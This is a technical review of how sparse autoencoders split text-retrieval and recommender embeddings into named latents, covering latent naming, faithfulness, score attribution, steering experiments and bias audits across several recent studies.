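A single coordinate of a text embedding mixes several concepts. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested this in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* using SimLM, a dense retriever with 768 coordinates. They gave a language model nine passages with high values on one coordinate and one random passage, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they used entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of coordinates, it succeeded 86% of the time.

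### How an SAE learns its dictionary

The entries of the dictionary are called latents, and each has its own direction. An SAE processes an embedding in three steps:

1. Multiply the embedding by a matrix of learned weights, which gives every latent a score.
2. Keep the $k$ highest scores and set the others to zero. The remaining scores are the latents' activations.
3. Multiply each active latent's direction by its activation, and add up the results to rebuild the embedding.

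The first two steps are the SAE's own encoder, which is separate from the encoder that made the embedding, and the third is its decoder. For an embedding $x$,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i w_i, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ is its direction, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training adjusts all the weights and directions to reduce $L$, the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Park and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of coordinates, and set $k$ between 32 and 128.

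An SAE that can use only 32 directions per text achieves the lowest loss with directions that are useful for many texts. These often correspond to a recognisable subject, even though the loss has no term for concepts.

Some SAEs limit the number of active latents with a penalty on the sum of the activations. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that this penalty can make the activations systematically too small, a problem the top-k rule avoids. Park and colleagues used a variant of that rule that keeps the highest $n \times k$ scores across a batch of $n$ texts, so a complicated text can have more active latents than a simple one. Both teams added a second loss term to revive latents that no longer activated for any text.

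### How latents get their names

Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini up to 30 of the passages that most strongly activated a latent and asked it to describe the latent in at most eight words. One description was "Pregnancy milestones and fetal development anxieties".

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a latent's name was enough to predict which abstracts would activate it. One language model named the latent after being given the five paper abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. A second model was given only the name and a new abstract, and rated its confidence from −1 to 1 that the abstract would activate the latent. The median correlation between these ratings and whether the abstracts did activate the latent was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy papers, depending on the SAE, and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science papers. They tested each latent on only six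 abstracts, so the score for any single name is uncertain.

Names become less reliable on other collections. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, named latents using one medical collection and ran a similar test. The average correlation was 0.44 on that collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. Five medical experts did much better, and their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. But those passages tested 30 latents drawn from the 60 with the best scores, so the result doesn't show how good the names usually are.

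A latent can also respond to a word instead of a concept. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) examined a passage about divorce lawyers' fees. One of its five strongest latents was named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which seems to combine two meanings of "court". An auditor who finds a latent named after an illness should therefore check, on texts from the system being audited, that it responds to the illness and not just to a word that has other uses.

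### Readable or faithful

An SAE describes only the part of an embedding that it can rebuild. Park and colleagues measured how much it misses, using SimLM's embeddings of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Their reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the error from using the average embedding for every text, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that average. They also repeated the odd-one-out test for each SAE and searched with the rebuilt embeddings, scoring the results by MRR@10, which is MRR with a score of zero for any answer outside the top ten.

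| Active latents | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 | Recall in top 1,000 | Odd-one-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original embeddings | – | 0.411 | 0.986 | – |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.16 | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.764 |

With more active latents, the rebuilt embeddings are more accurate but the individual latents are harder to interpret, probably because the extra latents capture small details that are hard to name briefly. O'Neill and colleagues found the same trade-off and suggest that larger SAEs learn finer distinctions that are harder for a language model to identify.

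The SAE with 32 active latents has the clearest latents, but its MRR@10 is a fifth lower than SimLM's. Its recall in the top 1,000 is almost unchanged, so the lost information mainly affects the order near the top, which is the part of the ranking people see. A short list of latents is therefore better at explaining why a passage was retrieved than why it ranked first instead of fourth. Before relying on such an explanation, an auditor should check that the rebuilt embeddings rank the passages in the same order as the originals.

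Kang and colleagues tried to preserve the rankings by adding a second loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_q \sum_{d} P(q,d) \log \frac{P(q,d)}{\hat{P}(q,d)}$$

$P(q,d)$ is document $d$'s share of the total score for query $q$, after exponentiating each score, and $\hat{P}(q,d)$ is the same share computed from the rebuilt embeddings. The loss is zero when the two agree. With 128 active latents, the rebuilt embeddings had an MRR of 0.346, compared with 0.361 for the original encoder, BGE. Searching with the latents' activations alone gave an MRR of 0.331 when training included this loss and 0.276 when it didn't.

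Bouchacourt and Brison instead trained their SAE on documents labelled as relevant. With 64 active latents, this raised BGE's NDCG@10 from 53.1 to 57.1 on the medical collection used for training, but lowered it from 38.2 to 31.9 on a nutrition collection. Such an SAE may retrieve well, but its training changes how documents are ranked, so it is a poor guide to why BGE ranked a document first.

### What people can tell from the names

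Park and colleagues tested whether the names help people, with six graduate students in machine learning as judges. In the first test, a judge saw the names and strengths of a passage's latents and had to pick that passage out from among nine random ones. The judges were right for 94.3% of 600 passages, but knowing the general topic would often have been enough because the other choices were random.

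In the second, harder test, a judge saw a query, two passages and the latents of all three, and had to say which passage SimLM ranked higher. Accuracy was 90.3% when both passages were relevant and in SimLM's top 1,000, and 93.8% when SimLM had missed one of two relevant passages. The most informative result is the 92.1% accuracy on pairs in which SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage above a relevant one. A judge who chose the more relevant passage would have got these pairs wrong, so the latents must have helped.

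The judges saw activations that Park and colleagues had reweighted to reduce latents that are active in many passages, because these tend to be vague. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had a raw activation of 4.94, and "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" had 0.90. After weighting, the values were 0.00 and 5.80. The weighted list is easier to understand, but SimLM doesn't use these weights, so an auditor who wants to explain its scores needs the raw values.

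### Dividing a score between latents

If a query and a document are both sums of latents, their dot product is a sum over all pairs of a query latent and a document latent. Write $a_i$ for the query's activations and $c_j$ for the document's, and leave out the constant $b$ for now:

$$q \cdot d \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, c_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)$$

Suppose the dictionary has a latent for nursing with direction (1, 0) and one for women with direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A query activates the nursing latent at 0.8 and the women latent at 0.2, and a document activates both at 0.5.

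| Query latent | Document latent | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nursing | Nursing | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Women | Women | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.10 |
| Nursing | Women | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Women | Nursing | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.06 |

The total is 0.80, which is also the dot product of the query's vector, (0.92, 0.16), and the document's, (0.8, 0.4). The last two rows are cross terms, which appear because the directions aren't at right angles, and they make up 0.30 of the total. If the query had activated only nursing, at 1.0, the document's "women" latent would still have added 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. An explanation that lists only the latents shared by the query and the document would leave out this contribution, which is the kind of effect a gender audit is meant to find.

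With 32 active latents on each side, there are 1,024 pairs, and at most 32 of them match a latent with itself. Most of the cross terms are probably small, but there are many of them. The dot product of the constant $b$ with a document's latents also raises or lowers that document's score for every query. The sum leaves out whatever the SAE does not reconstruct. Cosine similarity divides every term by the same two vector lengths, so each term's share of the score stays the same.

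Even an incomplete list can help diagnose a bad result. Park and colleagues looked at the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". SimLM's top 1,000 results didn't include the right passage, which was about viruses. One of the highest-ranked passages was about immune responses and shared an immune-system latent with the query. The right passage activated a latent for viruses that need host cells, but the query didn't.

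Bouchacourt and Brison avoid cross terms by computing the cosine between the two lists of activations, so each latent can only match itself. One query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs often used for acne. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The acne passage activated the latents for laboratories and surveillance more strongly but did not activate the "infant health" latent. This comparison explains the ranking by the SAE's activations, which may differ from the original embeddings' ranking.

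### Changing a latent and watching the results

A more direct test is to change a latent and see whether the score moves. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this on the original document embeddings. They removed the document embedding's component along the directions of the latents it shared with the query, then recomputed the cosine similarity. The similarity fell on average on all seven datasets they tried. It tended to rise when they instead removed latents that only the document had.

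Removing one latent can also remove part of another. In the nursing example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the document's vector turns (0.8, 0.4) into (0, 0.4), which deletes everything nursing contributed and most of what "women" contributed. The test therefore works better for a whole group of latents than for a single one.

Cai and colleagues also found that an ordinary SAE can give explanations that are true but useless. For a match between a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage about surplus value, it gave "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Their method adds small networks that use a document's embedding to predict the embeddings of its summary and two other kinds of rewrite. They then run the SAE on these predictions too. This produced the shared latent "Surplus value and capitalist profit", which was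 inactive in the document's original embedding. Such a latent could come from the added networks, so the removal test on the original embedding is an important safeguard. In that test, removing the latents found this way changed similarity more than removing the same number found by the ordinary SAE.

Kang and colleagues changed latents to steer search results. Strengthening the query's strongest latent in the relevant documents raised MRR to as high as 1.0. Bouchacourt and Brison object that the team used the same relevant documents to choose the latents and to score the result, so the test doesn't show that someone could find the right latent without knowing the answer. In an example closer to real use, Kang and colleagues changed latents in a query about the main purpose of a university education. Strengthening a latent about jobs and salaries raised the number of job-related documents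 in the top five from two to three, and strengthening one about learning and growth raised the number on that theme from three to five. They caution that the link between latents and results is only a correlation, and that steering may not always work as intended.

O'Neill and colleagues compared steering with having a language model rewrite the query. For 50 real queries from each field, they set one latent to zero and strengthened an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new results and picked the changed topics from five options. When the new query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, steering gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting. The team used only latents with very reliable names, so results for an arbitrary latent could be worse.

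### Broad latents and finer ones

A concept may not have a latent of its own. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on OpenAI embeddings of 425,000 abstracts and found that a latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. An auditor may therefore find one latent for religion in a small SAE but twenty for particular festivals and buildings in a larger one, even if the embeddings are the same.

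One dictionary can also contain both broad and narrow latents. O'Neill and colleagues group these latents into feature families, each with a "parent" that is active in many texts and several "children" that are each active in fewer. To find the families, they counted how often each pair of latents was active in the same abstract, kept the strongest links, and pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. The typical family had five to seven members. In the smallest astronomy SAE, a parent was active with its children about 11 times as often as the children were active with one another. In the smallest computer science SAE, the ratio was only 2.4, so the families there were less distinct. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* also reports some latents that recur across subject areas.

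So testing a single latent called "religion" isn't enough for an audit. A retriever could treat texts about one faith differently through a narrower latent, even if the broad one looks normal. An auditor should collect the whole family of latents, add up their contributions, and also examine each one separately. Only 23 to 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe reliably, so the auditor would still have to search the remaining latents by name.

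### Retrievers that search by latents

A search engine can also store the latents instead of the embeddings, listing the documents that activate each latent just as a word-based search engine lists the documents that contain each word. The table shows several teams' tests of this approach, measured by MRR on MS MARCO for the first two rows (counting only the top ten results for SimLM) and by average NDCG@10 on BEIR for the others.

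| Study | Retriever | Its usual scoring | Scoring by latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | SimLM | 0.411 | 0.368 |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE | 0.361 | 0.331 |
| Latent Terms | Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Latent Terms | Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| Latent Terms | GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The last three rows come from *Latent Terms* by Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained their SAEs on individual token vectors, before the retriever pools them. They then ranked documents with BM25, treating latents as words. Contriever may have improved because pooling can lose information that the token vectors keep. On a test designed to defeat retrievers with one vector per text, its recall in the top 20 rose from 0.03 to 0.51. Testing only the pooled vector can therefore miss information in the token vectors. About a third of the latents responded to a particular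 word, a tenth to a narrow concept, and the rest to a broad topic.

Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a retriever called SPLARE that was designed to use latents from the start. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B for search while keeping fixed an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents. SPLARE keeps up to 40 latents per query and 400 per document, and scores a match by multiplying the two activations of each shared latent and adding the products. It averaged 62.3 on a multilingual collection of search tests, compared with 61.7 for a similar model that uses words instead of latents and 70.9 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best dense retriever in the comparison.

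The main advantage for an auditor is that the latents are no longer an approximation. The score is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, with no cross terms and no reconstruction error. The auditor can list every document that activates a latent, or delete the latent from the index and rerun the queries to see its exact effect. But anyone who steals the index can get the same lists, so a latent that tracks an illness would make it easier to find documents about patients who have it.

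The names can still be wrong. In an example from Formal and colleagues, SPLARE matched a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule with an English passage about the British Indian Army in the Second World War. Mentions of India contributed 8.7% of the score and military casualties 6.5%, which makes sense, but 4.4% came from a latent named "references to corporate structure and business dynamics". The ten largest contributions add up to only 65% of the score, so an auditor who read only those would miss about a third of it. SPLARE takes its names from Neuronpedia, a public collection of latent descriptions. Those names describe the language model before it was trained for search, and that training may have changed what activates each latent. An auditor should rename the latents using the finished retriever.

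### Comparing whole collections

Latents can also show how two collections of text differ, even if nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the model's internal vectors. For each latent, they calculated the share of texts in each collection that activate it, and subtracted one share from the other. If a latent for legal threats is active in 30% of one collection and 10% of another, the difference is 20 points. They then used a language model to check the largest differences against the texts.

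Many of their findings concern chatbots. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in prompts 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, mentioned trade-offs increasingly often. Using a language model to find such differences by reading the texts directly cost two to eight times as much as their method and found smaller differences on average.

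The team also looked for latents that appear together more often than they would by chance, ignoring pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet". In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language appeared together with latents for race, gender and religion. An auditor could use this method to check whether a collection is skewed before blaming the retriever.

In another case, the team searched 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts appeared with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to maths problems ended with "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase and also used it when answering some programming questions. A language model that searched the same data for correlations didn't find this link.

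These latents come from a separate language model that reads the texts, so they show what a collection contains, not what a search engine's embeddings encode. But an auditor can make the same comparison between the top ten search results for two groups of queries, such as the left-leaning and right-leaning queries by Tang and colleagues. This could reveal differences in tone or subject that a count of left and right articles would miss.

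The comparison can only find differences for which the SAE has a latent. Jiang and colleagues found names for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and suggest that some are missing because Goodfire, the company that made the SAE, removed many of those related to harmful content. An auditor looking for hate speech or dangerous medical advice may need those latents, so they should check that an SAE detects known examples before concluding that such content is absent because the SAE found none.

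## Splitting user and item embeddings into named parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also split a recommender's vectors into latents, but naming these latents is harder than it is for text. A user embedding comes from clicks, purchases or ratings, so there is no text to read when a latent is active. Someone has to look at the histories of the users who activate it and work out what they have in common. Recommendations are also harder to explain, because each score depends on both a user vector and an item vector, and an SAE that reconstructs each of them fairly well can still change the ranking.

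### Why a user's vector is a weighted sum

Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, describe what people do as a mixture of behavioural modes, such as owning a dog or having a new baby. Each person has a few modes, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. Every action comes from one of these modes, and the weight is the probability that it comes from mode $k$. If mode $k$ produces action $z$ with probability $p_k(z)$, the person produces it with probability

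$$p(z) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(z)$$

Suppose the encoder gives each action a vector $f(z)$ and averages these vectors. Over many actions, the average approaches the expected value of $f(z)$:

$$u \approx \sum_z p(z)\, f(z) = \sum_k w_k \sum_z p_k(z)\, f(z) = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the average vector of the actions that mode $k$ produces. For example, dog owners' purchases might average (0.9, 0.1) and new parents' purchases (0.2, 0.8). The embedding of someone who buys 70% as a dog owner and 30% as a new parent would then be near 0.7 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.69, 0.31).

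An SAE rebuilds vectors in this form, as a sum of a few directions with positive weights. If it trains on enough users, its latent directions could converge to the $d_k$. The match is less close for short histories. If the person in the example has made only ten purchases, there is a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) that none comes from the new-parent mode, in which case the vector contains no information about the baby.

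The derivation is also only approximate for transformers, where an action's vector depends on the actions around it. It assumes that the encoder averages over the whole history, and Kozaczuk and colleagues only conjecture that modes appear in the same way when the encoder uses the vector at a single position.

### A test with known modes

Real data don't include a list of true modes, so Kozaczuk and colleagues invented 75 and gave each of 100,000 made-up shoppers between two and six of them. A language model wrote the purchase histories, which were typically about 55 orders long, with 5 to 20% of the orders unrelated to the shopper's modes. A transformer trained on these histories turned each one into a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers then tested whether an SAE with 300 latents could recover the modes from the vectors alone.

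The team compared the SAE with two older methods. K-means clustering groups similar users and describes each user by their similarity to each group's centre. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions where users' values along one direction are statistically independent of their values along the others.

| Method | Modes recovered | Accuracy of each user's weights | Correlation of one latent with its mode |
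| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 97% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| SAE, similar latents merged | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 59% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 | 0.30 |

A mode counts as recovered if a learned direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction. The accuracy column gives the average cosine between a user's estimated and true weights. A linear model fitted to the true weights reached 0.78, so no linear method could do much better.

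The SAE recovered 73 of the 75 modes, but it was worse at estimating how much of each mode a person has. Its individual latents correlated only weakly with the modes, partly because it often split one mode between several latents. An auditor who used this SAE would get a good list of what the embeddings encode but a much rougher description of any one person.

The older methods did better on simpler embeddings, made by averaging the vectors of product names and compressing the result to between 16 and 128 dimensions. At 16 dimensions, K-means recovered as many modes as the SAE, about 80%, and up to 24 dimensions it estimated people's weights as well as the SAE or slightly better. With 512 clusters instead of 75, K-means recovered more modes than the SAE up to 48 dimensions. From 48 dimensions upwards, ICA estimated the weights better than the SAE but recovered fewer modes. Kozaczuk and colleagues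 note that the simulation treats modes as independent, as ICA assumes. Real interests often go together, so ICA may do worse on real people.

All 75 modes are hobbies, tastes or household situations with recognisable products. None is an illness, a religion or a political view, so we don't know whether the SAE would recover a mode that shows in only a few purchases.

### Naming latents from people's histories

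To name a latent in real data, Kozaczuk and colleagues gave a language model the histories of ten users who strongly activated the latent and ten who didn't. For purchases, they included only product categories, because the embedding contained nothing about brands or prices, and they told the model not to guess at either. But they did ask it to infer users' characteristics, such as their stage of life. A name like "new parents" is therefore a guess based on purchases, and grandparents who buy a lot of baby clothes might activate the same latent.

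The model also gave each name a confidence score, and the team left out latents that scored below 0.6. This removed about a third of the latents for film viewers but only 7% for shoppers. The removed latents are still worth checking in an audit, because some may track something real that film titles don't show.

Some latents track how much people watch rather than what they like. A latent active in people who have watched hundreds of films can look like a taste for Hollywood films, since heavy viewers have seen most of them. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore compared the people who activated each latent with people who didn't but had watched about as many films. If the two groups had watched films from similar genres and periods, they renamed the latent "heavy-watcher engagement axis". An audit needs the same check, or it could mistake heavy users for a demographic group.

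An auditor can match latents to existing item labels without a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) computed the correlation between each latent's activation and each film genre, then picked the latent with the highest correlation for each genre. The strongest match was for horror, with a correlation of 0.71, and that latent was active for 88.5% of the horror examples. The average over 19 genres was 0.44, and the correlation for crime was only 0.29, so many genres have no latent that tracks them closely.

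Another way is to give the recommender histories that differ in a known respect. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, made up users who had chosen only from the most popular 10% of items and others who had chosen only from the least popular 10%. They then scored each latent $j$ by the difference between its average activations in the two groups, measured against the spread within them:

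$$d_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\mathrm{pop}} - \mu_{j,\mathrm{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\mathrm{pop}}^2 + \sigma_{j,\mathrm{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

If a latent averages 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, $d_j$ is 2, which is a large difference. The paper reports that weakening the latents with large positive scores and strengthening those with large negative scores gave less popular items more exposure, with little loss of accuracy.

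An auditor could use the same formula for gender, but made-up male and female users would only reveal latents that match the auditor's stereotypes. Using the histories of people who have stated their gender would be better. This requires labels, as a probe does, but it also shows which latents differ between the groups.

### Finding new parents with a plain-language query

Named latents let people search user vectors in ordinary language. Someone types a description, such as "new parents", a language model scores how relevant each latent's name is to it, and the system ranks users by how strongly they activate the relevant latents. Kozaczuk and colleagues tested this on the purchases of about 5,000 Amazon customers in the United States who had also answered a survey. The embedding was a compressed table of how often each person bought from 1,864 product categories in six months.

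In the survey, 5.2% of the customers said they had become parents in 2021, and 21.5% said they had moved. The team used purchases from 2021 onwards, so the test was to detect these events rather than predict them. Lift measures how much better a search does than picking customers at random. If 226 customers are new parents, lift is the share of new parents among the 226 highest-ranked customers, divided by the share among all the customers. The table gives averages over the two events.

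| Method | Lift | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 5.30 | 0.715 |
| ICA | 4.75 | 0.713 |
| K-means | 4.29 | 0.676 |
| Text embeddings of category names | 2.13 | 0.636 |

Because 21.5% of people moved, the lift for movers can't exceed 1 / 0.215 = 4.65, even if everyone on the list moved. The average of the two lifts is 5.30, so the lift for new parents must be at least 5.95, which means at least 30% of the 226 people at the top of that list were new parents. That is accurate enough for targeting ads, but any one person on the list could easily be misidentified.

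These results probably overstate how well the method finds life events in general. The team left out events such as divorce and changing jobs because too few people reported them or they didn't affect which categories people bought from. On six easier searches, such as finding future buyers of pet or gardening products, the SAE's lift was 1.93, compared with 1.86 for ICA and 1.85 for K-means.

The SAE's lead also depends on which model names the latents. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B for naming, the SAE's lead over ICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. They tested this on only one trained SAE, but part of the lead evidently came from the names.

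On film ratings, the SAE and K-means ranked people about equally well for 32 searches such as "fans of David Lynch films". The SAE missed fewer matching people entirely, giving a score to about 98% of them, compared with 81 to 85% for K-means. Its descriptions were also more varied. The five K-means clusters that best distinguished viewers of the Jurassic Park films were all kinds of comedy, while the SAE's top five latents had five different themes.

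### Searching for age, gender and occupation

One weakness of the film searches as a test is that both the correct answers and the latents' names came from film titles. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore also searched for 14 user groups based on self-reported age, gender or occupation, which no earlier step had used. The table shows averages over the 14 groups for SAEs trained on the vectors of two transformers.

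| Method | AUC | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, SASRec vectors | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| SAE, BERT4Rec vectors | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Text embeddings of film titles | 0.54 | 1.28 |

The people at the top of the lists were about twice as likely as average to belong to the right group, but the ranking of everyone was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.60. K-means also beat the text embeddings, so the SAE isn't needed for this effect. The averages don't show whether gender was easier to find than, say, occupation.

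The vectors can reveal an attribute even when a plain-language search for it gives a weak result. Roy and colleagues predicted gender from MovieLens ratings with an AUC of 0.86 by training a classifier on labelled users. A plain-language search has no labels and can use only latents whose names seem relevant. A language model given a list of films will name a latent after films, even if most of the users who activate it are women. An auditor who has labels should therefore use a probe and keep the search for unlabelled attributes.

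### Keeping the match between users and items

An SAE usually learns to rebuild vectors, but a recommender's output depends on how user and item vectors combine. Suppose a user is at (4, 0), and two items are at (0.50, 0.90) and (0.45, 0.10). Their dot products with the user are 2.0 and 1.8, so the first item ranks higher. If an SAE rebuilds the first item as (0.40, 0.90), its score falls to 1.6 and it drops to second place. An error of the same size in the other coordinate, giving (0.50, 0.80), wouldn't change the score. A loss that measures only distance is the same for both errors.

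Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, added a loss for the scores themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{pred}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S} \left(\hat{y}_{u,i} - \tilde{y}_{u,i}\right)^2$$

$S$ is a random sample of user-item pairs, $\hat{y}_{u,i}$ is the recommender's original score for a pair, and $\tilde{y}_{u,i}$ is its score from the rebuilt vectors. The recommender stays frozen, so only the SAE learns. Without this loss, the top 30 recommendations from the rebuilt vectors agreed poorly with the original ones. Increasing the loss's weight improved agreement, but too much weight made the latents less sparse and less coherent.

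Arviv and colleagues named their latents by showing a language model the items that activated each one most, then checked the names against the items' genre labels. In one film recommender, the comedy, horror and science fiction latents matched the genre labels for all of their top 50 films, but the crime latent matched for only 52% and the animation latent for 48%. One latent responded to popularity instead of a genre. The sparse autoencoder had only 22 latents for films, so it probably had none for many narrower interests.

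In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) put the SAE inside the recommender, between the encoder and the decoder, so the decoder receives the rebuilt vector. They used two recommenders: ELSA, a simple linear model, and MultVAE, which Ganhör and colleagues had trained against an adversary. If a company runs the system this way, the latents determine the actual recommendations, and there is no separate original model whose recommendations could differ.

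The loss in accuracy depends on the recommender. With ELSA, an SAE with 32 active latents kept 95% of the original Recall@20 (the share of held-out items in the top 20) and 94% of NDCG@20. Training the SAE to preserve the vector's direction instead of its exact position raised both figures to 97%. The same change made MultVAE's results much worse because its decoder depends on position.

Average accuracy may not reveal a loss of variety. Klenitskiy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside a transformer recommender with rebuilt versions and also measured the share of all films that appeared in at least one user's top ten.

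| Average active latents | NDCG@10 | Share of films recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 0.100 | 21.7% |
| 102 | 0.098 | 21.0% |
| 29 | 0.095 | 19.0% |
| 9 | 0.087 | 16.1% |
| 3 | 0.058 | 11.4% |

With 29 active latents, NDCG@10 fell by 5%, but the share of films recommended fell by 12%. The lost detail may matter most to people with unusual tastes, who could also be the people an audit is meant to protect. The team used 102 active latents for its other tests because that setting matched genres best. But the original vectors have only 64 numbers, so explaining them with 102 parts hardly simplifies them.

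Builders can avoid rebuilding vectors by training sparse ones from the start. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2026) did this for items that nobody had used yet, based on their text, images, audio or video. Its best sparse embeddings scored 17 to 76% higher on NDCG@20 than ordinary embeddings that took up the same storage. In the music data, an active entry made one particular genre about 14 times more likely than chance, on average. This method requires retraining the recommender, so it doesn't help an outside auditor examine an existing one.

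### Steering recommendations through latents

As in text search, changing a latent and watching the results is a way to test its name. Spišák and colleagues first scaled a user's latents $z$ so that they added up to 1, then mixed in the chosen latent $j$:

$$z' = (1-\alpha)\, z + \alpha\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 for latent $j$ and 0 for all others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a user's latents are 0.6 for musicals and 0.4 for film noir, adding "love story" with $\alpha$ = 0.15 gives 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15. In a test at this strength, the new recommendations for a user who liked classic Hollywood films included *Titanic* but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suit both the theme and the user's taste.

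To choose the latent for a theme, the team ran each film through the encoder separately and combined its activations with the tags viewers had given it. For each tag, they could pick either the latent that best represents it or the one most unique to it. With ELSA, mild steering ($\alpha$ = 0.1) moved recommendations closer to the chosen theme while keeping them relevant, and the representative latent worked better than the unique one. With MultVAE, the representative latents failed completely because many tags shared the same ones, and the unique latents worked only partly. A steering test may therefore fail because the tester picked the wrong latent, even if the embedding encodes the theme.

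Testing films one at a time may also miss attributes that show only in combinations of items, such as a pregnancy implied by several ordinary purchases. Spišák and colleagues suggest that testing several items together could reveal more.

Steering also works on items. Arviv and colleagues raised one latent in the vector for Bob Dylan, which moved him into the top 30 recommendations for people who mostly listened to metal, pop or electronic music. They also describe steering users under 18 towards children's films, but call all of these experiments preliminary. Someone with write access to the item vectors could promote a product or a political video in the same way, without changing anything a moderator would see. Auditors can detect this by recomputing the item vectors and comparing them with the stored ones.

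### Women's products are not the same as women

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, looked for gender in a matrix factorization model of the Amazon Fashion dataset, which has about nine million ratings. They used a nested SAE, also called a Matryoshka SAE, on the item vectors. It has to rebuild each vector several times, from its first 5 latents, then its first 10, and so on up to all 50:

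$$L = \sum_{m \in \{5,10,\ldots,50\}} \alpha_m \left\|x - \hat{x}^{(m)}\right\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalties}$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the vector rebuilt from the first $m$ latents, and $\alpha_m$ is the weight on that reconstruction's error. The first few latents have to be useful by themselves, so they should learn broad categories, with later ones adding detail. Training also includes a loss that preserves the match between users and items. As expected, early latents mostly got broad names like "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and later ones got names for specific kinds of clothing or footwear.

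A language model named each latent from the 25 items that activated it most. Six of the 50 latents responded to women's clothing, lingerie or shoes. Five of these were among the later latents, but one was the fourth, so an auditor can't rely on the order to find them. Alfasi and colleagues then multiplied the six activations by 1.5 or 0.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 users.

| Change to the six latents | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with the original list |
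| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 31% | 100% |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 97% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 97% |

The shifts are in the expected directions, but one percentage point is only half a product in a list of 50. The team didn't report what happens when six other latents are changed, so random variation could explain part of the difference. Larger multipliers, up to 16, raised the share of women's products further. The recommender was also inaccurate. With the rebuilt item vectors, only about one top-ten list in 80 contained a product the user had chosen. The team attributes this partly to how few ratings most users gave.

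Even a large shift would not have shown that the model encodes users' gender. The study had no information about who the users were, and it named the latents from products alone. These latents may activate for a man who buys presents for his wife but not for a woman who buys men's jeans. Reducing the share of women's products could also make the recommendations worse for many women without making the treatment of men and women more equal.

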